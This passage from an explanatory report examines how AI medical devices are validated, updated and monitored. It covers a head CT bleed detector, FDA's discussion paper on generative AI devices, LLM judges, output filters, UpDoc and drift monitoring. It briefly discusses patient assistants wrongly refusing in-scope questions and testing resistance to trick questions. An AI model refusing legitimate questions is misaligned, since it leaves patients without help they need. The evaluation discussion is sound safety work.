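where d is the share of bleeds on which the versions disagree. In this example d is 8%, so the test needs about 1,710 bleeds, more than the network sees in a year and a half. If the versions had 70 of their 80 misses in common, d would be 2% and about 430 bleeds would be enough. A manufacturer that plans to retrain every year will therefore need new test scans from several networks, or will have to reuse old ones.

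### A real update under a US plan

Fibresolve analyses chest CT scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that scars the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared Fibresolve's second version with its first on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had IPF. Some of the researchers work for the manufacturer, which developed the new version under a plan the FDA had authorised.

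Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6%, and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%. The versions disagreed on 10 patients, and the published totals imply that the new version was right about 8 of them and the old version about 2. The paper also reports a p-value of 1.00 from McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results. The test compares the number of patients who switched from positive to negative with the number who switched the other way. Each version gave 63 positive results, so five patients must have switched in each direction, which gives a p-value of 1.00 even though 10 results changed.

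The study is good evidence that the new version is not much worse than the old one, but weak evidence that it is better, because the 95% interval for the change in sensitivity runs from −1.2 to +9.1 points. The plan's margin was also generous. It allowed sensitivity to fall by up to 10 points from 41%, which would mean missing about a quarter of the patients the first version detected. The researchers acknowledge that they reused the patients from the first version's main study, so this was not an independent validation.

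The update added a second type of model and three new inputs: age, sex and a measurement of lung capacity. In ISO's terms, that is closer to redesign than to retraining. A US plan can therefore cover more than new parameters, provided the manufacturer specifies the change beforehand. The first version remains in the product as a fallback for patients without the new inputs, who were 29 of the 300.

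### Returning to a previous version

If an update goes wrong, the manufacturer can restore the previous version. This is a risk control, so the manufacturer needs evidence that it works. ISO's 2026 draft calls for simulating the restoration and checking that it creates no new risks and does not increase existing ones. One question in the FDA's guidance is whether the manufacturer has criteria or a plan for restoring an earlier version.

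The old version may no longer be as safe as it was. If the update added support for new scanners, restoring the old model brings back its 80% sensitivity on their scans. It would again miss the 40 bleeds in every 1,000 that only the new version flagged, while radiologists might still be following advice written for the new version. A technical mistake, such as restoring the old model but keeping the new operating threshold, could add to the problem.

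The manufacturer could test the return on a copy of a hospital's system before releasing the update:

1. Install the new version, process some scans and give the order to go back.
2. Run stored scans through the restored version and check that the scores match its original ones.
3. Run recent scans, including some from the new scanners, and check that the old version still meets its acceptance criteria.
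4. Confirm that no scan has dropped out of the queue during the switch and that radiologists can see which version produced each result.

The test should also measure how long the return takes. Suppose a faulty update cuts the model's sensitivity to 70%. With the same catch and override rates as before, radiologists would miss 67 bleeds a year instead of 25, or about 0.8 more per week. A week's delay might cause no harm in one network, but across 100 similar networks it would lead to about 80 more missed bleeds.

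Restoring the old version does not help patients whose scans the faulty version has already processed. One network handles about 385 scans a week, few enough that the manufacturer could run them all through the restored version and ask radiologists to look again at any it flags that the faulty version did not. Some of those patients will already have gone home, so the hospital needs a way to call them back.

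## Devices that produce open-ended answers

A manufacturer can restore an earlier version only if it still has one. A company whose device runs on another firm's language model may not have one, because the supplier can change or withdraw the model. Devices that write text or plan actions are also harder to test. The head CT software either flags a scan or doesn't, so a tester can count its errors, but nobody can list everything a language model might write.

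The FDA defines generative AI as models that imitate the structure of their input data to produce new content, such as text, images or audio (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). ISO's guidance on machine learning excludes devices that use generative AI, so their manufacturers have less to guide them.

### What changes when a device writes text

Suppose the manufacturer of the head CT software adds an assistant for patients who go home after a scan. Patients type questions about symptoms and medicines, and the assistant answers them using another company's language model. It gives 10,000 answers a year, and 1% of them are harmful, meaning a patient who followed the advice would be in serious danger. All figures for the assistant are illustrative.

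Even with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are 10¹⁵⁰ ways to arrange 50 words. Most are nonsense, but too many sensible answers remain for anyone to check them all. A question may also have several right answers. "Call an ambulance" and "go to the emergency department now" are both good replies to a patient who has started vomiting, so a tester can't mark an answer by comparing it with one reference text.

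The assistant's answers to the same question can also vary. Suppose the assistant tells the vomiting patient to wait until morning in 1 run out of 100. A tester who asks the question once has a 99% chance of missing the fault and would have to ask it roughly 300 times for a 95% chance of seeing it. Testers therefore need to repeat each question.

The risk of harm can also build up over a conversation. If each of eight answers had an independent 1% chance of being harmful, 7.7% of conversations would contain at least one harmful answer. The true figure could be higher if later questions are more dangerous, as when a patient begins by asking what a headache tablet does and ends by asking whether to stop taking a blood thinner.

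### The FDA's discussion paper

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI-enabled medical devices, and it took comments until 19 October. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, according to the agency's notice, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It proposes no change of policy, sets no expectations for the evidence in future submissions and leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers. Covington warns in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that formal policy could be months or years away.

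The paper suggests judging risk on a grid, with one axis for how independently a function acts and the other for how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong output would be. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on the first axis.

| Activity | What the patient assistant might do (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Gives information without directing action | Explain what a head CT scan can show |
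| Gives information that directs action | Tell a patient to return to hospital at once |
| Acts under a clinician's supervision | Prepare an order for a second scan, which a doctor approves |
| Acts autonomously | Order the second scan itself |

Moving down the table generally raises the risk, but the consequences matter as much. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash is low-risk, while advice on adjusting an insulin dose is high-risk, although both only provide information. Among autonomous actions, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection carries less risk than starting a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke.

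Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes in detail how the FDA might classify a function. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make an instruction less directive. A function for patients might rank as more dangerous than the same function for clinicians, because patients are less able to spot a wrong answer. The FDA would also count unnecessary emergency department visits as harm, so the assistant would not pass if it sent every patient back to hospital.

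Manufacturers can't yet use the grid to work out what they need to do. Covington points out that the grid doesn't specify which functions count as medical devices, how much evidence each region requires, or how the regions match the three existing classes of device.

### Ten things to test

According to MedTech Dive, the paper says the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large to test. It therefore draws on medical training, where examiners test a doctor's competence without trying every case the doctor might meet. The first stage is benchmarking, which tests the device on standard sets of tasks outside clinical care. Innolitics lists ten elements, and a manufacturer would choose those that suit the device's use and risk.

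| Element | What a tester would examine |
|---|---|
| Recognising emergencies | How soon the device tells the user to seek help; false reassurance and needless alarm |
| Staying within scope | Attempts to trick it, gradual drift off the subject, and refusals of proper questions |
| Expressing uncertainty | False confidence about disputed or outdated information |
| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions and special groups of patients |
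| Gathering information | Follow-up questions, and settling on a diagnosis too soon |
| Calculation | Doses by weight or kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values |
| Communication | Plain language, empathy, pressure on the user, automation bias |
| Robustness | Repeated runs, rewordings, the order of the inputs, long conversations |
| Performance across groups | Demographics, dialects, accents and levels of literacy |
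| Planning and acting, for devices that do so | Errors in the tools it uses, and human checks before irreversible steps |

The manufacturer would test the finished device, not the language model alone. This is sensible because the instructions, the documents the software retrieves and the safety filters can all change an answer. A high score by the underlying model on a medical examination would therefore be weak evidence that the head CT assistant works well.

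Public benchmarks also have weaknesses. A language model may have processed the test questions during training, most models may already score near the maximum, and the questions may not resemble those real patients ask. The FDA asks whether independent organisations could keep test sets secret, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Secrecy would help keep the questions out of training data, but it wouldn't make them more like those of real patients.

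A list of subjects also does not set a passing score. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the paper does not cover the design requirements from which manufacturers would derive their acceptance criteria. Someone still has to decide whether 100 harmful answers a year from the assistant are acceptable.

### Five forms of clinical confirmation

The second stage checks the device in conditions closer to real care. The paper describes five approaches and doesn't call for a prospective study of every device. The last column gives the main gap each approach would leave for the patient assistant.

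| Approach | What happens | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The device answers stored questions from real patients | How patients would reply to its follow-up questions |
| Shadow deployment | The device runs in a live setting, but its output doesn't reach patient care | Whether patients understand its advice |
| Standardised patient interactions | Trained actors play patients | How frightened or confused patients describe their symptoms |
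| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge how it handled real cases | Whether patients act on answers that clinicians approve |
| Prospective study | Investigators follow people as they use the device, sometimes in a randomised trial | Harms too rare to appear in the study |

The first two approaches suit the head CT software much better than the assistant. A scan stays the same whatever the software reports, but a patient's second message depends on the assistant's first reply, so a tester using stored questions or hidden answers can examine only the opening of a conversation.

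### From a benchmark to a patient at home

A device with a high benchmark score can perform considerably worse in use. Suppose the assistant receives 100 written cases in which a patient should return to hospital, each listing every relevant symptom, and gives the right advice in 95.

At home, only 80 of 100 such patients mention the decisive symptom. The assistant advises 95% of those 80 correctly but only 30% of the other 20, so 76 + 6 = 82 patients get correct advice. If 85% of the 82 follow it, about 70 return to hospital. The benchmark measured only one of the three steps (mentioning the symptom, getting correct advice and following it).

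A device that produces open-ended answers could plausibly perform worse in clinical use than in testing, since even a simpler device, IDx-DR, detected a smaller share of cases in its clinic trial than in laboratory images. Microsoft tested MAI-DxO on simulated cases, so the results don't show how well the system would question an anxious patient who forgets to mention a medicine.

Whether 70 out of 100 is good depends on what patients would have done without the assistant. If 60 of the 100 would have returned anyway, the assistant helps, but if 75 would have, it does harm despite its 95% benchmark score. Wilson Sonsini reports that the FDA asks whether to compare some devices with the care people would get without them, including no care at all.

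### Scoring an answer

Testers often score a generated answer with a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should contain. Suppose a patient writes that the scan was clear this morning, but the headache is worse and the patient has vomited twice. The rubric might look like this:

| Item | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the patient to go to the emergency department now | 4 | 0 | 4 |
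| Explains that a scan can miss a bleed | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Asks about blood thinners | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Uses plain language | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids recommending painkillers that increase bleeding | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 6 |

A patient who needs hospital care might get a thoughtful answer that says to wait until morning, or a single sentence that says to go to hospital. A rubric could give both answers the same total score, although only the first could kill the patient. A rubric for a safety test therefore needs some items that every answer must satisfy, whatever its total score, and the manufacturer should report how often answers fail those items as well as the average score.

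According to Innolitics, the FDA wants rubrics that draw on clinical guidelines or that experts have validated, and assessors who are independent of both the manufacturer and the developer of the language model. Experts will still disagree, so the manufacturer should decide before the review starts how many of them must object for an answer to count as harmful. Suppose two doctors read the same 1,000 answers and each marks 20 as harmful, but only 10 of these are the same. Although they agree on 98% of the answers, the rate of harmful answers is 1% if both must object and 3% if one objection is enough.

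The paper also suggests comparing the device with a panel's consensus or with a median clinician in practice. The panel is usually the stricter standard, because specialists with time to confer should make fewer mistakes than one doctor in a busy clinic.

### When a language model is the judge

Reading 10,000 answers at two minutes each would take a doctor 333 hours. A second language model could score them overnight, and the paper allows for this, provided the model meets the same expectations of independence as a human expert. Innolitics, a consultancy that builds such systems for manufacturers, suggests having people score 1,000 reports instead of 10,000 and using those scores to train a model to score the rest.

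The judge's mistakes matter most when harmful answers are rare. Suppose 100 of the assistant's 10,000 answers are harmful, and the judge flags 90% of the harmful answers and 5% of the harmless ones. It would then flag 90 harmful answers and 495 harmless ones.

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless answers | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

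The measured rate of harmful answers is 5.85%, almost six times the true rate. If the manufacturer knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can correct the result:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that gives (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0085 ÷ 0.85 = 1%.

The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the judge's specificity. If doctors check the judge on 1,000 answers, of which 990 are harmless, the 95% margin of error on its specificity is about 1.4 percentage points either way. Within that margin, the corrected rate could be anywhere from zero to about 2.6%. To narrow the margin to half a point, doctors would have to score about 7,300 harmless answers, which would remove most of the saving from using the judge.

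A lenient judge, by contrast, makes the assistant look safer than it is. If 1% of answers are harmful, a judge that flags 60% of the harmful answers and 0.1% of the harmless ones would report a rate of 0.7%. This judge is right about 99.5% of all answers, but a judge that passed everything would still be right about 99% of them. Overall agreement with doctors is therefore a poor test of a judge.

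The judge is better used to choose which answers doctors read. Doctors could read all 585 flagged answers and find the 90 harmful ones, then read a random 1,000 of the 9,415 that the judge passed. If they found one harmful answer in that sample, the 95% upper bound on the number of harmful answers among all 9,415 would be about 45. The manufacturer could then report with 95% confidence that no more than about 135 of the 10,000 answers, or 1.35%, were harmful. The doctors would have read 1,585 answers instead of 10,000.

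A judge that runs on the same language model as the assistant may make the same mistakes. If neither classifies vomiting after a head injury as urgent, the judge will pass answers it should flag. This is a good reason to measure the judge's sensitivity separately for each serious kind of error.

### Controls on what the device can write

The simplest control is for the manufacturer to limit the assistant's scope, for example to questions about recovery after a head scan, and have it refuse everything else. Testers can test this limit with trick questions and long conversations, but they also need to count the in-scope questions that the assistant refuses. A patient who asks about "a funny turn" may be describing a seizure, and a refusal could leave them without help.

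A filter checks each answer before the patient sees it. Suppose 100 of an assistant's 10,000 answers are harmful, and the filter blocks 90% of the harmful answers and 2% of the harmless ones. Patients would see 10 harmful answers instead of 100, but the filter would also block 198 harmless ones, and the patients who missed those would need another source of advice, such as a nurse on the telephone. The manufacturer has to measure the share of harmful answers blocked using harmful answers that the assistant itself produced, because a filter that blocks obviously dangerous instructions may pass a reassuring answer whose only fault is a missing warning.

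A clinician who reads the answers before they go out could also catch harmful ones. At two minutes each, the 10,000 answers would again take 333 hours a year, and someone would have to be available at night. If the reviewer caught 80% of the harmful answers, 20 would still go out. Fluent text may encourage automation bias, so the manufacturer would have to measure how many harmful answers reviewers catch, as it would for radiologists. Reviewing a sample of answers afterwards takes less time, but it protects only later patients.

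The strongest option is to put a fixed protocol between the language model and any clinical decision. The model would turn the patient's message into answers to, say, ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient has vomited or takes a blood thinner. A rule written by clinicians would then select one of a few approved instructions. Ten questions have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of answers, so a tester could check the rule's output for every combination.

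This design confines the uncertainty to the first step. The model can still record "no vomiting" when the patient wrote "I keep being sick", but that is an ordinary classification error, and the manufacturer can measure the model's sensitivity. However, the assistant could no longer give useful advice about a problem that the ten questions don't cover.

### The UpDoc insulin device

UpDoc is prescription software that helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin. The FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025 (K253281). Patients report their blood glucose, meals, symptoms and insulin doses by typing, chatting or speaking, and the software tells them what dose to take next.

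The FDA clearance papers describe a conversation service, the UpDoc Agent, and a separate clinical service. The instructions depend only on a treatment protocol set by the patient's clinician. By default, a single adjustment can't change the dose by more than 20%. The software doesn't interpret symptoms. If a patient reports a symptom the protocol doesn't cover, the system locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

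This is close to the fixed protocol described above and has the same weak point. If a patient says "sixty" and the software records 160, the protocol could raise a dose that it should have lowered. The 20% limit reduces the harm, since a patient on 20 units would get at most 4 more, but it doesn't prevent the error. Asking the patient to confirm the number on the screen would be a natural additional control.

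There is little public evidence about this risk. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* records no clinical studies. The manufacturer submitted software tests, a risk analysis and studies in which patients and clinicians carried out the critical tasks, and the FDA found these adequate. The summary doesn't give the number of participants or an error rate for speech or chat. The lack of clinical studies is easier to defend for the dose calculation, which resembles that of an older product, d-Nav, than for the conversational feature, which d-Nav doesn't have.

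UpDoc also has a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's summary refers to six categories of change but lists five: default values, insulin products, dosing features, the user interface and methods of entering data. Every change must keep the dosing logic deterministic, and data imported from a new source must match manually entered values exactly. Requiring an exact match is reasonable for a glucose meter that sends a number, but no test can prove that spoken entry has an error rate of zero. Even 3,000 spoken readings without a mistake would only put an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on the error rate.

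### Whether any authorised device uses generative AI

IntuitionLabs reports that UpDoc's manufacturer describes it as the first cleared medical software with language models that patients use directly. But after the discussion paper came out, a spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised a generative AI-enabled device.

The FDA's two public documents on UpDoc don't settle the matter, because neither mentions a language model. The disagreement may be about a definition. In a 2024 paper for its advisory committee, the FDA used the term for devices in which generative AI is "integral" to the output or functionality. A regulator could reasonably decide that a language model that only collects data and passes on instructions doesn't meet that definition, but a patient who talks to UpDoc every day might consider the model integral.

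The FDA has cleared a device that, according to its manufacturer, uses language models for conversation and fixed logic to calculate the dose. It has not authorised any device that it counts as generative. UpDoc's clearance is a precedent for keeping a language model out of the clinical decision, but it offers little guidance on how to judge a model that makes that decision.

Companies are developing products that generate clinical content. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA has given breakthrough status to tools from Aidoc and a Radiology Partners subsidiary that would interpret chest X-rays and draft the reports. This status offers companies closer contact with the agency during development.

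### When the supplier changes the model

A manufacturer can lock the parts of a device that it owns. If the language model belongs to a supplier, the manufacturer also needs a contract that keeps the tested version available and requires notice before any change. Innolitics advises companies to negotiate both. Even with such a contract, the supplier may eventually retire the tested version, and the manufacturer would have to test a replacement before then or withdraw the device.

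The FDA asks how manufacturers should detect and assess such changes. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the options range from recording the change in the manufacturer's own quality system, through following a predetermined change control plan, to getting FDA authorisation before the change takes effect. UpDoc's plan doesn't list replacing a language model among its categories, so the manufacturer would have to assess separately whether that change needed a new submission.

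Innolitics has proposed running a test every night to catch unannounced changes. This would quickly reveal a model that had started to answer in the wrong language or ignore its instructions. Smaller changes are harder to detect, especially if an automated judge does the scoring. Suppose the assistant answers 500 new questions a night, and an update doubles its rate of harmful answers from 1% to 2%. With the judge described earlier, the expected number of flags rises only from 29 to about 34, and the actual number typically falls 5 above or below the expected one by chance. Detecting the change reliably would take about 6,900 answers, or two weeks of testing.

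The FDA has also suggested a voluntary master file, in which a supplier would give the agency confidential information about its model. The file could include the source of the training data, known failures in healthcare and a commitment to announce updates. Device manufacturers could refer to the file with the supplier's permission. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that a file would not authorise the model for any use, and that each manufacturer would still have to show that its own device is safe and effective. A supplier that earns little from medical customers may see no reason to take part.

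### Less certainty before release, more monitoring afterwards

The discussion paper asks whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before release if the manufacturer monitors it more closely afterwards. Innolitics has argued for this since 2024. It says a study before release covers one version and one group of patients and comes when a young company has no revenue, while monitoring finds failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics would gain from the change, because it sells this kind of work to manufacturers.

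The argument is strongest for things that no earlier test can measure, such as a supplier's next model or the behaviour of patients who have used the assistant for a year. It is weaker for errors that testing could have found with little extra work. If 0.5% of the assistant's answers were harmful, a test of 300 answers would have a 22% chance of including no harmful ones, while a test of 3,000 would have almost no chance of missing them all. Doctors would need about 90 hours to read the extra 2,700 answers.

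If the manufacturer skipped that work and instead had doctors review 100 randomly chosen answers each month after release, the doctors would take two months, on average, to find the first harmful one. By then, about 8 patients would have received harmful advice. If 100 hospital networks used the assistant and the number of reviews stayed the same, more than 800 patients would have received it. A manufacturer that wants to rely on monitoring could limit this harm by starting with a few hospitals and agreeing in advance on the result that would make it stop.

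Monitoring also has to detect the harm, but a patient who dies after following bad advice to stay at home may never appear in the manufacturer's data. Relying on monitoring is therefore easier to justify for advice about a rash, where mistakes are usually visible and reversible, than for advice about a head injury.

One US programme already allows something similar. Companies in the FDA's TEMPO pilot can collect data from real use while exempt from premarket authorisation, MedTech Dive reports. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to provide cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone.

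### Responses from industry, medicine and patients

The FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Much of the disagreement is about how to use the grid and who should be responsible after release.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the grid as a way to plan risk controls and evidence, but not as a new classification system. It asks for objective criteria and worked examples, because two manufacturers might otherwise place the same device differently. It also fears that sharp boundaries would lead companies to design around the categories instead of reducing risk.

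The Chamber also objects to "competency" because the word suggests a general, human-like ability. It prefers tests of specific tasks, which would show where a device is and isn't reliable. In practice the difference may be small, because the ten benchmarking elements already include specific tasks such as calculating a dose. The Chamber's concern is still fair, because people could easily trust a device too much if it passes something like a medical examination.

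It also opposes treating functions for patients as riskier by default. It argues that the risk depends on the safeguards between the output and any clinical action, so a tool that prepares questions for a later appointment differs from one that recommends changing a medicine today. The head CT assistant would be high-risk on either view, because nobody checks its advice before the patient acts on it.

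Medical and industry organisations have taken several positions, some before the paper appeared. The American Medical Association calls for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation. The American College of Radiology says the FDA needs to update its pathways for generative AI, while the manufacturers' association AdvaMed says existing powers are enough (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI*). The American Hospital Association has suggested that detailed monitoring plans could streamline clearance, according to the trade magazine 24x7.

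MedTech Dive reports that in an earlier consultation on monitoring AI devices, patients asked for stronger reporting after release, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the reporting, and device companies opposed new requirements. Under the proposed trade, if manufacturers get lighter testing before release but resist new duties afterwards, patients face the extra uncertainty without the monitoring that was meant to justify it.

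Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomed the FDA's attention to monitoring and told MedTech Dive that vendors should ensure their products keep working but don't always do so. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, wants closer oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. The discussion paper covers only medical devices, so a patient who finds the head CT assistant too restrictive could put the same question to a general chatbot that has none of its controls.

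## Checking after release that controls still work

Monitoring after release is as important for the head CT software as for a chatbot. Suppose that tests before release found a sensitivity of 92%, and that radiologists caught 80% of the model's misses and wrongly overrode 1% of its correct flags. (All figures for this device are again illustrative.) Those results become less reliable as the scanners, patients and radiologists change, so even a locked model is subject to drift, a gradual and unintended change in performance.

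Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, list three changes in data that can make a model less accurate:

- In covariate shift, the inputs change but the same input still has the same right answer. For example, a new scanner produces noisier images.
- In label shift, the condition becomes more or less common. If 2% of patients had a bleed instead of 5%, the head CT model could still detect 92% of bleeds, but only 16% of its flags would be correct instead of a third.
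- In concept drift, the same input has a different right answer. This would happen if radiologists began to count tiny specks of blood that they used to ignore.

This list leaves out changes in the device's users, such as radiologists who come to read unflagged scans less carefully.

### What to settle before release

As with the limits on risk, the manufacturer should decide before release what counts as a bad result. Its plan should cover the acceptable range of performance, the data it will collect, the result that will trigger action, and who will act.

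The acceptable range depends on how much margin the device has. At 92% sensitivity, the model and the radiologists together miss about 25 bleeds a year, which is already the limit. At 90%, they would miss 29. The manufacturer would like to detect a fall this small, but that takes a long time, so the plan has to state the smallest fall that monitoring can reliably detect.

The hospital usually owns the data, so the manufacturer needs an agreement on which scans will get a confirmed diagnosis, who will make it and how soon. The trigger should lead to a specific response, such as a second reading of unflagged scans while engineers look for the cause, then retraining or a return to the previous version if necessary.

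Someone also needs the authority to respond. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026) reports that Marcus Schabacker, head of the patient safety organisation ECRI, urged hospitals to decide who has that authority before they introduce a device. The article separates three decisions: overriding a single result, suspending the device across a unit, and declaring it safe to use again. A radiologist can make the first alone, but a hospital that hasn't assigned the other two may leave a faulty device running all weekend.

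Few manufacturers seem to plan for surveillance after release. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found such a plan for only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA.

### Inputs, outputs, diagnoses and overseers

Each kind of monitoring detects different problems.

| What to monitor | Measures for the head CT software | What they can reveal | What they can't reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
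| Inputs | Make of scanner, slice thickness, patients' ages | A new scanner, within days | Whether the model performs worse on it |
| Outputs | Share of scans flagged, spread of scores | A gross fault, such as the wrong operating threshold | Which flags are correct |
| True diagnoses | Sensitivity and specificity | Whether the model has become less accurate | The cause, or a recent fall |
| Overseers | Catch rate, override rate, reading time | Whether radiologists rely on the software too much | Whether the model itself has changed |

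Monitoring inputs and outputs takes little effort because it needs no diagnoses, but it can miss a serious decline in performance. At 92% sensitivity, the model flags 2,820 of 20,000 scans a year, or 14.1%. At 85%, it flags 2,750, or 13.75%. The difference is about one flag a week, while chance alone typically moves the weekly count by 7 in either direction. Detecting the change from the share of flagged scans would take about 84,000 scans, which is more than four years of scans for the network.

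Changes in the inputs can also be harmless. With enough scans, a statistical test will detect a trivial difference in patients' ages, and a hospital that investigated every such difference would soon stop paying attention. Dolin and colleagues therefore propose separate tests for a change in the data and for a loss of performance. The null hypothesis of the performance test is

M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ

where M₀ and M₁ are the model's performance before and after release, and τ is the largest drop that the user will tolerate, based on what matters clinically. In their scheme, a detected change in the data leads to the test of performance, and then to a search for the patients affected. They acknowledge that tests on complex data such as images can have low power. It would be safer to check some diagnoses all the time, because a change that the first test missed would otherwise never lead to the second.

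A record that clinicians opened each scan isn't enough to monitor their oversight. Schabacker gives the example of an X-ray that a clinician must review. A brief glance meets that requirement, so a record of the review doesn't show how often clinicians catch serious errors. Recording reading times would reveal a sudden fall from 90 seconds to 20, but faster reading isn't necessarily careless.

The hospital needs about 42 of the model's misses to have a 90% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The network has 80 misses a year, so collecting enough takes about six months even if someone finds them all independently of the radiologist. Adding stored misses to the queue would be faster.

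### How long a fall in sensitivity goes unnoticed

Suppose the model's sensitivity falls from 92% to 85%. To have a 90% chance of detecting this, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the manufacturer needs this many confirmed bleeds:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.92 × 0.08) + 1.282 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) ÷ (0.92 − 0.85)]² ≈ 167

The alarm goes off if the model has missed 20 or more of the 167 bleeds. It would miss about 13 at the old sensitivity and 25 at the new one. The hospital network sees 1,000 bleeds a year, so collecting 167 takes two months if someone checks every patient's diagnosis. If the network can check only a random tenth of patients, it takes 20 months.

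| Sensitivity falls to | Confirmed bleeds needed | Wait with every diagnosis checked | Wait with a tenth checked | Extra bleeds missed during each wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,726 | 21 months | 17 years | 7 or 66 |
| 88% | 466 | 5.6 months | 4.7 years | 4 or 35 |
| 85% | 167 | 2 months | 20 months | 2 or 22 |
| 80% | 64 | 3 weeks | 8 months | 1 or 15 |

The last column counts bleeds that both the model and the radiologists miss, beyond the usual 25 a year. A small fall does more total harm than a large one because it takes much longer to detect. With a tenth of diagnoses checked, a fall to 85% leads to 22 extra missed bleeds and serious harm to about 4 patients.

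These figures underestimate the wait. The calculation treats 92% as exact, although a test on 487 bleeds leaves a margin of error of about 2.4 points either way. It also assumes a sudden fall in sensitivity, and a gradual one takes longer to detect. If the manufacturer tolerates a drop of 2 points, it has to show that sensitivity is below 90%, which takes about 362 bleeds, or more than four months.

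Combining data from several hospitals shortens the wait. Ten networks of this size would supply 167 bleeds in six days, or in two months if only a tenth were checked. However, if sensitivity fell to 85% in one network, the average across all ten would fall only to 91.3%. Pooling therefore helps detect faults that affect every hospital, such as a bad update, but a local change such as a new scanner needs local monitoring.

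### Repeated looks and sequential tests

A 5% chance of a false alarm applies to one test. If the manufacturer tests a new batch of 167 bleeds every two months, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%

After five years it is 79%. Testing the growing total after every new bleed, without correcting for repeated testing, would eventually produce a false alarm even if the model never changed.

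The manufacturer can divide the 5% between the year's tests, as it would between several versions of a model. With four tests a year at 1.25% each, it needs about 232 bleeds per test instead of 167, so each test takes nearly three months.

Sequential tests are designed for repeated looks at the data. A common one, the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, keeps a running score. For the head CT software, each confirmed bleed that the software missed could add 8 points, and each one it flagged could subtract 1, with the score never going below zero. The points reflect how strongly each result suggests that sensitivity is 85% rather than 92%. A miss is 1.9 times as likely at 85% sensitivity as at 92% (0.15 ÷ 0.08), while a flag is 0.92 times as likely (0.85 ÷ 0.92). The logarithms of those ratios are in a proportion of about 8 to −1.

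At 92% sensitivity, each bleed lowers the score by 0.28 points on average (0.08 × 8 − 0.92), so the score stays near zero. At 85%, each bleed raises it by 0.35 points. With the alarm set at 60 points, a model still at 92% would cause a false alarm about once in 5,600 bleeds, or every five and a half years. A fall to 85% would set off the alarm after about 145 bleeds on average, and a fall to 70% after about 35, which is less than two weeks. The batch test would need the full 167 bleeds in either case and would cause a false alarm about every three years.

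This version again assumes that the original sensitivity is exactly 92%. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) developed a CUSUM that estimates the model's starting performance from data and keeps updating the estimate. Its alarm limit changes over time to keep the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period at a chosen level. This false-alarm guarantee depends on a correct statistical model of how scores relate to outcomes.

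### Late and missing diagnoses

The easiest source of diagnoses to check the model against is the radiologists' reports, but these leave out any bleed that both the model and the radiologists missed. The model's apparent sensitivity therefore depends on how well the radiologists read the scans.

| True sensitivity | Catch rate | Flagged bleeds in the reports | Unflagged bleeds in the reports | Apparent sensitivity |
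|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 80% | 911 | 64 | 93.4% |
| 85% | 80% | 842 | 120 | 87.5% |
| 85% | 60% | 842 | 90 | 90.3% |

The software appears to perform better when the radiologists rely on it more. In the last row, the model has got worse and the radiologists have become less careful, yet measured performance falls less than when only the model got worse.

Verification bias arises when a patient's chance of getting a confirmed diagnosis depends on the device's output. It is most extreme when a clinic follows up only flagged patients. Every confirmed case is then one the device flagged, so the device's apparent sensitivity is 100% no matter how many cases it misses.

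To estimate how many cases a model misses, reviewers can confirm the diagnosis for a random sample of unflagged patients and weight the results to represent the whole group. For example, if a panel rereads a tenth of the network's 17,180 unflagged scans and finds 8 bleeds, the model missed an estimated 80. At €10 a scan, this would cost about €17,000 a year. Because the estimate is based on only 8 bleeds, the 95% interval for sensitivity is wide, from about 87% to 97%.

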